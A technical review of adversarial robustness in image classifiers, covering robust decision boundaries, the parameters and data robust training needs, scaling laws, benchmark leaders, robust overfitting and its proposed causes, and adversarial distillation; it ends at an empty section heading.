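Morris and colleagues find that the robust boundary approaches the Bayes boundary as the budget ε shrinks, while Zhang, Peng and Yang find distributions where a robust classifier should erase whole regions. The results differ because Morris and colleagues keep the distribution fixed. Its regions keep their widths, so once ε is small enough, none of them is narrow enough to be worth erasing. Zhang, Peng and Yang look for the worst distribution at each budget, so they can always choose one with regions narrow enough to be worth erasing.

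The scales also agree. For β = 1, erasing a region is beneficial if it is narrower than about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Morris and colleagues show that, even if the Bayes boundary is irregular, the robust classifier agrees with the Bayes classifier at points deeper than order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ inside a region, so only narrow regions can disappear entirely.

The theorems also concern different quantities, and many examples can remain vulnerable to attack even when the boundary barely moves. In the one-dimensional example with ε = 0.1, the threshold moves by 0.077 and clean error rises by 0.04 points. But robust error is 1.6 points above the lowest possible clean error, almost entirely because of correctly classified examples near the threshold. Halving ε to 0.05 recovers about three quarters of the lost clean accuracy but removes only about half of the excess robust error.

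## Why the shared boundary needs larger models and more data

Most of the theorems above concern classifiers that can use any region and have access to the whole distribution. A real network has a limited number of parameters and learns from a finite set of images. Robust training needs more parameters and more images than ordinary training, partly because a boundary that separates whole balls may have to be more complicated than one that separates points.

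### From points to balls

Suppose two red points lie at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and a blue point lies at (0, 0.4). The horizontal line at height 0.2 separates the colours. Circles of radius 0.3 around the points don't overlap, because the blue point is 1.08 away from each red one, so a robust classifier exists. But its boundary can't be a straight line. If both red circles are on one side of a line, everything between them is on that side too, up to a height of 0.3, and the blue circle reaches down to 0.1. A straight line works only up to a radius of 0.2, while the red and blue circles stay apart up to 0.54.

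In *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022) look for the same situation in image datasets. For each training image $x$, they find the $d$ nearest images of another class, where $d$ is the number of input values (3,072 for CIFAR-10). A flat boundary in $d$ dimensions can separate $d+1$ points whatever their labels, unless the points all lie on one hyperplane, so it can separate $x$ from these neighbours. They then calculate the distance $r'$ from $x$ to the neighbours' convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. In the example above, the hull is the segment between the red points, and $r'$ is 0.4. A perturbation of size $r'$ can turn $x$ into one of these weighted averages, which no flat boundary can separate from all the neighbours.

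The threshold $R^*$ is the smallest $r'$ in the dataset. If perturbed images keep their class, robust training with a budget of $R^*$ or more provably needs a boundary with more flat pieces around at least one image. The threshold is conservative because it is calculated with only $x$ moving. When the neighbours can move as well, a flat boundary fails once the budget exceeds half that distance, as it did in the example.

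The table compares $R^*$ with the largest budget at which no two balls of different classes overlap. All distances use the ℓ2 norm. The last column gives the share of all pairings of an image with another class in which $r'$ is less than half the distance to the nearest neighbour.

| Dataset | Largest budget without overlap | $R^*$ | Share needing a more complicated boundary before the balls touch |
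|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.788 | 0.255 | 20.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.375 | 0.578 | 5.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.799 | 0.906 | 0.2% |
| MNIST | 1.199 | 1.654 | 0% |

On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the balls remain separate over a wide range of budgets at which flat boundaries no longer suffice. (Elsewhere, the paper gives $R^*$ for SVHN as 0.525, which is still below the overlap limit.) On the other two datasets, the method doesn't show that robust training needs anything more complicated than flat boundaries.

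CIFAR-10's usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is just below $R^*$. With the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker can exceed 0.578 in ℓ2 distance by changing 340 of the 3,072 values by the full amount. This comparison is rough because the nearest blend may differ from the image by more than 8/255 in some values, which would put it outside the ℓ∞ ball.

Kienitz and colleagues also checked whether robust networks learn such boundaries. They tested 13 published robust models, and copies of the same networks retrained in the ordinary way, on the 132 CIFAR-10 blends closest to their original images. In the four comparisons they describe in detail, the robust models gave 79% to 94% of the blends the same class as the original image, compared with 50% to 62% for the ordinary ones. The robust models had evidently extended each class further towards its neighbours. This evidence of a more complicated boundary is indirect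 and comes from 132 of 450,000 blends, most of them too blurry to show a recognisable object.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundary more directly. Around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the direction in which the boundary is closest, then for the closest direction at right angles to that, and so on. Adversarial training had moved the boundary further away and made it flatter near the images. This is compatible with Kienitz and colleagues' theorem, which compares the simplest boundaries that could do each job, because ordinary training doesn't necessarily find the simplest one. A boundary can also be fairly flat near each image and still have many bends overall. Paiton and colleagues also found that, after adversarial training, a greater variety of classes lay just across the boundary for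 eight of the ten categories, which could be one source of extra complexity.

### Parameters

In their original experiments, Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of model size on MNIST by starting with a tiny network and repeatedly doubling the size of its layers. After ordinary training, the smallest version classified clean digits well. After PGD training, it predicted the same class for every image, which made it robust but useless. Larger versions became both accurate and robust.

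On CIFAR-10, making a residual network ten times wider raised its clean accuracy from 92.7% to 95.2% with ordinary training and from 79.4% to 87.3% with PGD training. The clean accuracy lost to adversarial training shrank from 13.3 points to 7.9, so a good part of the original loss came from using too small a network. Extra width alone did little for robustness, raising accuracy against PGD attacks only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

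Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a theoretical reason why robust networks might need many parameters. They measure smoothness with the Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that a function's output can change per unit of distance. If a classifier outputs +1 at an image and $L = 2$, for example, the output stays positive everywhere within a distance of 0.5. Bubeck and Sellke prove that a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy labels in $d$ dimensions must satisfy, apart from constants and logarithms,

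$$L \ge \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

About $n$ parameters are enough to fit the labels, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$. For CIFAR-10, a smooth fit takes about 154 million parameters instead of 50,000. With only 50,000 parameters, $L$ would have to be at least about 55.

The proof assumes isoperimetry, a property of normal distributions and some others, under which a smooth function is nearly constant over most of a high-dimensional space. On a typical input, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ differs from its average by only about $L/\sqrt{d}$. To fit $n$ unpredictable labels, it must deviate much further on all $n$ inputs, which any one function does with probability about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

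The law gives only a necessary condition, so a network with 154 million parameters isn't automatically robust. The law also requires smoothness throughout the space, whereas adversarial training needs stable predictions only near the data. If natural images effectively occupy far fewer than 3,072 dimensions, the required number of parameters may be much smaller.

Even a network that fits its training data smoothly may not be robust on new data, and Bubeck and Sellke left the connection between the two as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, work on that connection. A perturbation of size $\rho$ can change the output of a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ by at most $L\rho$. If the mean squared error on the clean training data is $e$, the error on perturbed training data is therefore at most $(\sqrt{e} + L\rho)^2$. On new data the error is at least $\sigma^2$,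 the noise in the labels, because no model can predict noise. So

$$\text{increase in robust error from training to test} \;\ge\; \sigma^2 - (\sqrt{e} + L\rho)^2$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, $e = 0.01$, $L = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the robust error is at most 0.04 in training but at least 0.25 on new data. A smooth model that has memorised noisy labels can therefore appear far more robust in training than it is on new data.

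More and colleagues use this gap to derive lower bounds on $L$. Over all functions with a given $L$, the bound is of order $n^{1/d}$, the same as in an earlier version of the law that needs no isoperimetry. Over only those functions with a small robust error, the bound also depends on the perturbation size. Neither bound is informative for images. On CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004, and the second bound is vacuous unless an unspecified constant is below about one half. The bounds also don't involve the number of parameters, so they don't show how large a robust network has to be.

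### Examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robust learning can need many more examples even when the best classifier is a simple one. In their model, two classes follow normal distributions centred at $\theta$ and $-\theta$ in $d$ dimensions. The coordinates of $\theta$ have a typical size of 1, and the standard deviation of each input value is a small multiple of $d^{1/4}$. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of ε, which is at most 1/4 and not extremely small. Ignoring constants, the numbers of examples needed are:

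| Goal | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| High clean accuracy | 1 |
| High robust accuracy | Between $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ and $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ |

The lower limit for robust accuracy holds for every learning method and every type of classifier, so a better algorithm or a larger network can't get around it.

The $\sqrt{d}$ comes from small errors in the weights. A natural learning method multiplies each example by its label, +1 or −1, and uses the average as the weights $w$ of a linear classifier. With $n$ examples, each weight is off by about $d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$. On a clean input the errors mostly cancel, and the score is about $d$. An attack makes the errors add up. As with any linear model, it lowers the score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, which is about $\varepsilon\, d \cdot d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$ here. This drop stays below $d$ only if $n$ is larger than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

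For example, let every coordinate of $\theta$ be +1 or −1, let the standard deviation be $0.5\,d^{1/4}$, and let ε be 0.25. With $d = 10{,}000$, a single example gives more than 99.99% clean accuracy but a little under 50% robust accuracy. With $d = 1{,}000{,}000$, a single example still gives more than 99.99% clean accuracy, but robust accuracy gets close to 50% only with ten examples. A hundred times as many dimensions therefore require ten times as many examples. The weights $\theta$ would be almost perfectly robust in both cases, so a robust classifier exists, but the learner doesn't have enough data to find it.

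The $\sqrt{d}$ rate depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are each +1 or −1, where linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. Rounding the inputs first removes that need, much as it removed the trade-off in Nakkiran's example. So the rate can't serve as an estimate for photographs, but it shows that robust training can fail for lack of data and not just because the training method is flawed.

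### Extra images, real and generated

Adding real images to CIFAR-10 greatly improves both clean and robust accuracy. RobustBench lists WRN-70-16 (267 million parameters), from Gowal, Qin and colleagues' 2020 study, with and without extra images. The extra images raised its clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and its robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. A much smaller WRN-28-10 from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reached 89.69% clean and 59.53% robust accuracy with extra images that another model had labelled.

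Researchers have since replaced most of the real images with generated ones. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained one on CIFAR-10's own training images, used it to generate images of each class, and added these to TRADES training with a weight of 5. All the networks in the table below are WRN-70-16, and the first row is Gowal and colleagues' model without extra images.

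| Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million | 400 | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| 5 million | 800 | 92.58% | 67.92% |
| 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Training also gets longer from row to row, and the last row uses larger batches, so some of the improvement may come from these changes rather than from the number of images.

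Better generated images can make up for having fewer of them. With one million images from the newer diffusion model, a WRN-28-10 reached 63.35% robust accuracy. An earlier group needed 100 million images from an older diffusion model to reach 63.38% with the same architecture, and their classifier's clean accuracy was 3.6 points lower. People can't tell the two diffusion models' images apart, but the newer model has a better Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones.

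Generated images help even when the generator was trained only on the classifier's original 50,000 training images. The generator can fill in plausible images between the originals, which gives the classifier more balls to enclose and less freedom in the gaps, but it can't add new facts about what cats look like. Results on Tiny-ImageNet suggest that new information helps much more. One million images from a generator trained only on Tiny-ImageNet raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. When the generator was trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset, robust accuracy reached 31.30%, and clean accuracy rose from 51.56% to 65.19%.

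Diffusion models can also help without generating more images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes training a classifier to match a diffusion model's internal features. This consistently improved adversarial training across several datasets, beyond the benefit of generated images alone.

### Scaling laws and a predicted plateau

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined how far larger models and datasets could take adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, with seven levels of image quality. They then fitted the loss under attack with a formula that can be written as

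$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+F)^{\kappa}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of images, $F$ is the FID (lower is better), and the other letters are fitted constants. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second. Neither shrinks the third, which is higher when the generated images are worse, so poor images limit robustness at any network or dataset size.

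Image quality also affects how best to divide training compute between network size and number of images. With good images, the best network size grows as the 0.56 power of compute and the best number of images as the 0.43 power. With a hundred times more compute, the network should therefore be about 13 times larger and train on about 7 times as many images. With the worst images, it should be 29 times larger and train on only 3.5 times as many, because additional bad images help little.

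Bartoldson and colleagues found that earlier record-setting models had a poor balance between model size and amount of training data. One of their networks had robust accuracy about one percentage point higher than Wang and colleagues' best model, with about a third of the size and the same training compute.

Their formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited compute and perfect generated images. Matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. Their best model used somewhat more than $10^{21}$, so the estimate extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude. It also assumes the same kind of network and training, so a better method could change the curve. But they found that people also score only about 90% on these images, because roughly a tenth of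 the attacked pictures no longer look like their original class. If so, part of the models' remaining error comes from flaws in the test.

### The present leader

Bartoldson and colleagues' best model was still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list for perturbations of up to 8/255 in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranked it first in June. The model is a WRN-94-16 with about 366 million parameters, trained on 300 million generated images, and has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

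The second-place model in Bunzel's comparison, with 75.28% AutoAttack accuracy, is the same network with an added operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. An attack that works around this operation lowers the model's accuracy to 73.10%, so the operation seems to have made the model harder to attack with standard tools without making it more robust. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench ranks Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 first, with 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy.

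Progress on these lists has slowed. All 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel collected for this budget date from 2018 to 2024. The ten most robust have an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, 5.85 points below the best ordinary model. Most of that difference comes from the ordinary model's architecture and training, since WideResNets reach only about 95% to 96% with ordinary training. Compared with ordinarily trained WideResNets, the most robust model loses perhaps 2 or 3 points of clean accuracy, while the WRN-34-10 that Levi and Kontorovich trained without extra images loses 10. Scale has therefore removed most of the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, even though each class still has a single boundary for its clean and perturbed images. Scale has improved robustness less, and an attacker can still fool the most robust model on more than a quarter of the test images.

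### Large pretrained vision models

More training data may not be enough to make a model robust without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks covered parts of the picture with geometric patterns, changed its style or corrupted it in other ways. Ten times as much training data lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2 points on average, and a model ten times as large lowered it by 13.4.

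At that rate, halving the attack success rate for a typical model trained on 22 billion images would take about 4,000 times as much data. Even the 3.2 points may overstate the effect of data, since the models with more data also tended to be larger. Choosing the images carefully seems to matter more. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3%, and the next most robust models were trained on about 155 times as many images.

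These attacks made visible changes with no fixed budget, and the attacker couldn't see inside the model. Small perturbations computed from the model's gradients are a harder test. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images and captions them. The table gives each version's average score on four benchmarks while an attacker perturbs the images.

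| Adversarial training | Average score under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuning of the image encoder on ImageNet | 20.1 |
| Web-scale training of the encoder, then adversarial training on visual instructions | 61.5 |

The first version also uses an image encoder that was trained on a huge collection of web images, yet it has almost no robustness. Large datasets help against these attacks mainly when the training images are perturbed too. The fine-tuned encoder was trained with a perturbation budget of 2/255 and the web-scale version with 8/255, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the amount of adversarial training from the effect of its strength.

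Extra computation at inference doesn't replace adversarial training either. McDonald and colleagues let InternVL 3.5 reason for longer before it classified attacked images, and its robustness barely improved. After they adversarially fine-tuned its image encoder, longer reasoning helped significantly.

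## Robust overfitting

Larger networks and more images make an adversarially trained model more robust. But with extra passes over the same images, its robust accuracy on the test images eventually falls, even as it keeps rising on the training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this effect robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*.

### The fall after the first learning-rate cut

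Rice and colleagues repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with a Wide ResNet. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1, and they divided it by 10 at epochs 100 and 150 out of 200. Robust accuracy against ten-step PGD reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Clean accuracy rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the decline in robust accuracy.

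They found the same pattern on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Robust accuracy at its peak | At the end of training | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The ImageNet result is noisy, since final accuracy varied by about 9 points from epoch to epoch. With an ℓ2 budget of about 0.5, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 2.7 points.

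Ordinary training behaves very differently. A network can fit every training image perfectly without losing test accuracy, so people usually train for as long as they can afford to. Rice and colleagues checked whether the usual explanations for this carry over. Making the network wider raised the peak but left a large gap between the peak and the end. Lowering the learning rate more gradually made the curve smoother, but the model still overfitted and its peak was lower. (They distinguish all this from catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse that affects training with one-step attacks.)

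### Why early stopping became standard

The simplest remedy is to keep the weights from the epoch where robust accuracy peaks. Choosing that epoch by test accuracy would slightly inflate the reported result, so Rice and colleagues chose it using 1,000 training images they had held out. The weights they selected had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best weights from any epoch.

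Early stopping also changed how researchers ranked methods. TRADES had reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which seemed a large improvement over standard adversarial training. With the same architecture and attack settings, Rice and colleagues got 57.7% from standard adversarial training just by stopping early. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* points out that the TRADES code already stopped one epoch after the learning-rate cut, so much of its reported advantage probably came from early stopping. In April 2020, Rice and colleagues noted that their early-stopped models ranked first under AutoAttack among CIFAR-10 defences trained without extra data.

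The usual remedies for overfitting did no better than early stopping. Penalising large weights, masking part of each image and blending pairs of images gave between 44.8% and 51.2% at the end of training. Only combining early stopping with extra unlabelled images clearly beat early stopping alone, reaching 59.8%.

The drawback of early stopping is that training ends when the model has fitted only part of the training set. In a typical run, robust accuracy on the training images is about 60% when robust test accuracy peaks, and 80% or more at the end of training. Ideally, the model would keep learning from those images without its robust test accuracy falling, but this requires knowing what causes the fall.

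### Labels that no longer fit

One explanation for robust overfitting is that perturbed images keep their original labels. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that a perturbation makes an image more ambiguous, while its label stays fully certain. If a group of cat pictures should count as "cat" with probability 90% after the attack, labelling all of them "cat" is equivalent to mislabelling a tenth of them. Even a slight shift in these probabilities matters because it affects every image in the training set.

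They prove a lower bound on this noise. Apart from sampling error,

$$\text{label noise} \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M$$

Here $q$ is the average probability that a clean image's label is right, $L$ limits how fast that probability changes with the image, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are its smallest and largest curvature within the ball. For small budgets, the bound grows with ε and with the ambiguity of the clean images. If every clean image is unambiguous ($q = 1$), it doesn't guarantee any noise. This fits their experiments, where overfitting weakened when they used a smaller budget or trained only on the images that were easiest for an ensemble of models.

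In their most informative experiment, they perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a new network normally on this fixed set. The new network clearly overfitted when the perturbations were large, for example 16/255. Training on images with random noise of up to 80/255 caused no overfitting, even though the noise was strong enough to make test error comparable. So image distortion alone can't explain the overfitting, and the attack doesn't need to change during training for it to occur.

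Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, reach a similar conclusion from a different direction. They gave CIFAR-10 images completely random labels and trained with TRADES, and the network still classified almost all of the perturbed training images "correctly". A large network therefore has enough capacity to memorise whatever label a perturbed image carries. (Standard adversarial training failed on random labels because its gradients were unstable, but it succeeded when they started with clean images and phased in the perturbed ones.)

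They propose that the network first learns the easy images and then, after the learning-rate cut, memorises one-hot labels for the hard ones. To check that an image's difficulty is a property of the dataset, they trained two networks from different random starts and ranked the training images by their loss under attack. More than 90% of image pairs were in the same order in both rankings.

Both groups replace the certain labels with softer ones. Dong, Liu and Shang first train one robust network, then use its predictions on perturbed images to train a second. They divide the first network's logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, then mix the result with the original label:

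$$\text{target} = \lambda\, p(x'; T) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{label}$$

They choose $T$ and $\lambda$ to fit held-out perturbed images as well as possible, which gave $T = 1.47$ and $\lambda = 0.8$ on CIFAR-10. With these values, if the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, the target probabilities are 65%, 23% and 12%. Training with these targets raised AutoAttack accuracy at the end of training from 41.42% to 48.80%. With the less carefully chosen values $T = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, accuracy was 46.33%.

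These targets also loosen the shared boundary. If the first network gives a perturbed cat image 10% for "cat" and 85% for "dog" after temperature scaling, the target is 28% "cat" and 68% "dog", so the second network learns to put it on the dog side.

Dong, Xu and colleagues penalise the network for departing from a running average of its own predictions from earlier epochs. Their method raised final AutoAttack accuracy from 41.84% to 49.62%, but clean accuracy fell by 2 points.

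The term "label noise" is open to objection because a person still sees a cat after an attack with a budget of 8/255, so in that sense the label is right. The argument depends on a weaker claim, that the features a network can use point less clearly to "cat" after the attack. Genuine labelling errors also harm robustness. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that when networks memorise wrong labels in a dataset, their error under attack rises much faster than their ordinary test error.

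### Sharp loss surfaces

Another explanation concerns how sharply the loss changes with the weights. Training finds weights where the loss on the training images is low, but the loss on the test images is usually lowest at slightly different weights. This mismatch raises the test loss more when the loss surface is sharp. Suppose the training loss is $a w^2$ for a single weight $w$, and the test loss is $a(w - 0.1)^2$. Training ends at $w = 0$, where the test loss is 0.01 if $a = 1$ but 1 if $a = 100$.

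Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, plotted the robust loss while moving a network's weights in random directions. The loss surface was flat until robust accuracy peaked at epoch 103, then became steadily sharper. Earlier studies had failed to find this link between sharpness and robust overfitting. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to reusing the same perturbed images for every set of weights instead of generating new ones for each set.

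Their remedy perturbs the weights as well as the images:

$$\min_{w}\; \max_{\|v_l\| \le \gamma \|w_l\|} \; \rho(w + v)$$

Here $\rho$ is the robust loss, $v$ is the change to the weights, and $\gamma$ limits that change in each layer $l$ to about 0.5% or 1% of the size of the layer's weights. After PGD has perturbed the batch, the algorithm changes the weights by one step in the direction that raises the loss. It calculates the update at these changed weights, then applies it to the original weights. This adds about 8% to training time. On CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy against 20-step PGD from 44.44% to 54.73% at the end of training and from 52.79% to 55.39% at its peak. Random changes to the weights had almost no effect until they were large enough to disrupt training.

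*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) measured sharpness as the average rise in robust loss under random weight changes. Models with flatter loss surfaces tended to have lower robust loss on test images, with a correlation of 0.85. One exception was averaging the weights over training, which people often recommend because it finds flat regions. By this measure, it gave a slightly sharper surface than standard training. It made the final model 2.8 points more robust, but robust accuracy still fell by 7 points from its early-stopped value.

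Sharpness may also be a symptom of memorisation. In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, standard training ended with 10.7% robust error on the training images, while training with adversarial weight perturbation ended with 43.1%. Perturbing the weights evidently kept the network from fitting many of the images, so it may help by preventing memorisation of hard labels. Conversely, *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) found that training on softened labels also produces a flatter loss surface. An experiment that changes flatness without changing how well the network fits its training set would help separate the two explanations.

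### Features that several classes share

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) examines which features the network loses as it overfits. It distinguishes class-specific features, which indicate a single class, from cross-class features, which several classes share. Wheels, for example, are evidence for both "automobile" and "truck".

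Their measure uses the last layer of the network, where the logit of class $i$ is a sum over features:

$$z_i = \sum_j g_j(x)\, W_{ij}$$

The value $g_j(x)$ is the strength of feature $j$ in the image, and $W_{ij}$ is its weight for class $i$. For each class, Wei and colleagues average each term of this sum over the perturbed test images of that class. They then compare the resulting lists for every pair of classes by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if no feature contributes to both classes. Suppose wheels, a low roof and a cargo bed contribute 3, 1 and 0 to "automobile" and 3, 0 and 1 to "truck". The similarity is 0.9. If the contributions change to 1, 3 and 0 for "automobile" and 1, 0 and 3 for "truck", it drops to 0.1.

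Adding up the positive similarities gives a score that can reach 90 with ten classes. The table shows this score and robust accuracy for networks that Wei and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with three budgets.

| Stage of training | Budget of 8/255 | Budget of 12/255 | Budget of 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 / 36.9% | 15.6 / 29.8% | 14.4 / 23.8% |
| Peak | 25.6 / 47.8% | 18.9 / 38.7% | 17.5 / 31.3% |
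| End | 9.0 / 42.5% | 8.7 / 34.1% | 8.4 / 28.1% |

Use of shared features therefore rises until the peak and then drops well below its early level. Wei and colleagues found the same decline from the peak to the end of training on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with ℓ2 attacks and in a vision transformer. Under ordinary training, the score was lower and barely changed toward the end.

Their explanation starts with the labels, which assign all the probability to one class. A wheel raises the logit for "automobile", but also for "truck". Early in training this helps, because wheels separate automobiles from the eight other classes. Once the network has learned that, much of the remaining loss on an automobile comes from the probability it still gives to "truck", where the target is zero. The network can lower its training loss further by relying less on wheels and more on a feature that only automobiles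 have. On new images, it then has less other evidence to use when an attack hides that feature. Wei and colleagues show an automobile that the network classified correctly under attack at its peak but not at the end of training. At the peak, its prediction depended on the whole car, including the wheels, but at the end it depended only on the curve of the roof.

A larger budget should make the network give up shared features sooner. Wei and colleagues show this in a model with three classes, where each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. Each feature that is present is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. All class-specific features have one weight, and all shared features have another. They prove that adversarial training gives the shared features a positive weight only below some threshold budget, while class-specific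 features keep a positive weight for any budget below $\mu/2$.

The threshold is easy to work out. When the network compares the correct class with a rival, the feature those two share raises both logits equally and cancels. The comparison depends on the feature that the correct class shares with the third class. The loss counts only the strongest rival, so what matters is the weaker of the two shared features, which averages $\mu - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$. An attack reduces the difference that each feature makes by $2\varepsilon$. Shared features are therefore worth using only if

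$$\varepsilon < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right)$$

With $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.36.

Wei and colleagues also prove that shared features help robust classification, but their theorem compares the correct class with only one rival at a time. In the same example with ε = 0.4, giving shared and class-specific features equal weight raises the chance that the correct class outscores a particular rival under attack from 66% to 71%, but lowers the chance that it outscores both rivals from 66% to 57%. So in this model, dropping the shared features at that budget may be the better choice. The model also trains on the whole distribution, so training and test data don't differ and there is no overfitting. The evidence that forgetting shared features causes the fall in robustness therefore has to come from the experiments, which are correlational. Nobody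 has yet forced a network to keep its shared features and checked whether its robustness lasts.

The real networks match the theory up to the usual budget of 8/255. At 2/255, use of shared features hardly changed between the peak and the end of training, and there was little overfitting. As the budget rose to 8/255, the networks lost more shared features and more robust accuracy. Above that, the fall in robust accuracy shrank, from 5.3 points at 8/255 to 3.2 at 16/255. Wei and colleagues' explanation is that networks trained with these larger budgets learn fewer shared features and so have fewer to forget. But these networks also reach a lower peak robust accuracy. As a share of the peak, the fall was 11% at 8/255, 12% at 12/255 and 10% at 16/255, so the lower peak may account for most of the shrinkage.

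Soft labels fit this account well. If the target gives an automobile some probability of being a truck, the network is no longer penalised for using wheels. When Wei and colleagues trained a network on another robust network's predictions, the trained network's use of shared features hardly changed between the peak and the end of training. In their three-class model, softening the labels raises the threshold budget and increases the weight of shared features below it.

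### Robust teachers that fail

Distillation trains one network, the student, on the predictions of another, the teacher. In adversarial distillation, the student learns to match a robust teacher's probabilities on perturbed images. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, found that across a collection of published robust models, teachers with higher AutoAttack accuracy tended to produce less robust students. If soft labels prevent overfitting, more robust teachers should produce better students.

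They trace the failures to training images that the student's architecture can't learn to classify robustly. A larger teacher may classify such an image with near certainty, using features the student can't represent. The gradient of the distillation loss with respect to each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. If the teacher gives "cat" 99% and the student can only reach 50%, the gradient keeps pushing the student's probability up until it rises some other way, such as by memorising accidental details of that image. If the teacher also gives 50%, the gradient for that logit is zero.

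Lee and Chung prove that this happens in a two-layer network whose weights cannot represent one of two robust features. With a confident teacher, the student memorises noise and its robust test error is at least about one half. The error approaches zero with an uncertain teacher, even though both teachers are equally good on the images the student can learn.

They compared two teachers on CIFAR-10 using five distillation methods. They measured each teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images by the entropy of its predictions, which is 0 when the teacher is completely certain and 2.3 when it splits probability evenly over the ten classes.

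| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | Student's clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Fall in robust accuracy from its peak (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 84.33% | 40.68% | 7.23 |
| 1.882 | 85.10% | 50.59% | 0.53 |

These are averages, but every method did better with the uncertain teacher. The two teachers also differ in architecture and training, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty. In a second experiment, Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones. Overfitting worsened under standard adversarial training and with the confident teacher, but robust test accuracy stayed stable with the uncertain teacher.

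A network's own earlier weights can also serve as the teacher. Weights from the peak reduced the student's overfitting, while weights from the end of training made it worse. Soft labels therefore help only if the teacher hasn't already memorised the hard images.

### How much robustness the remedies recover

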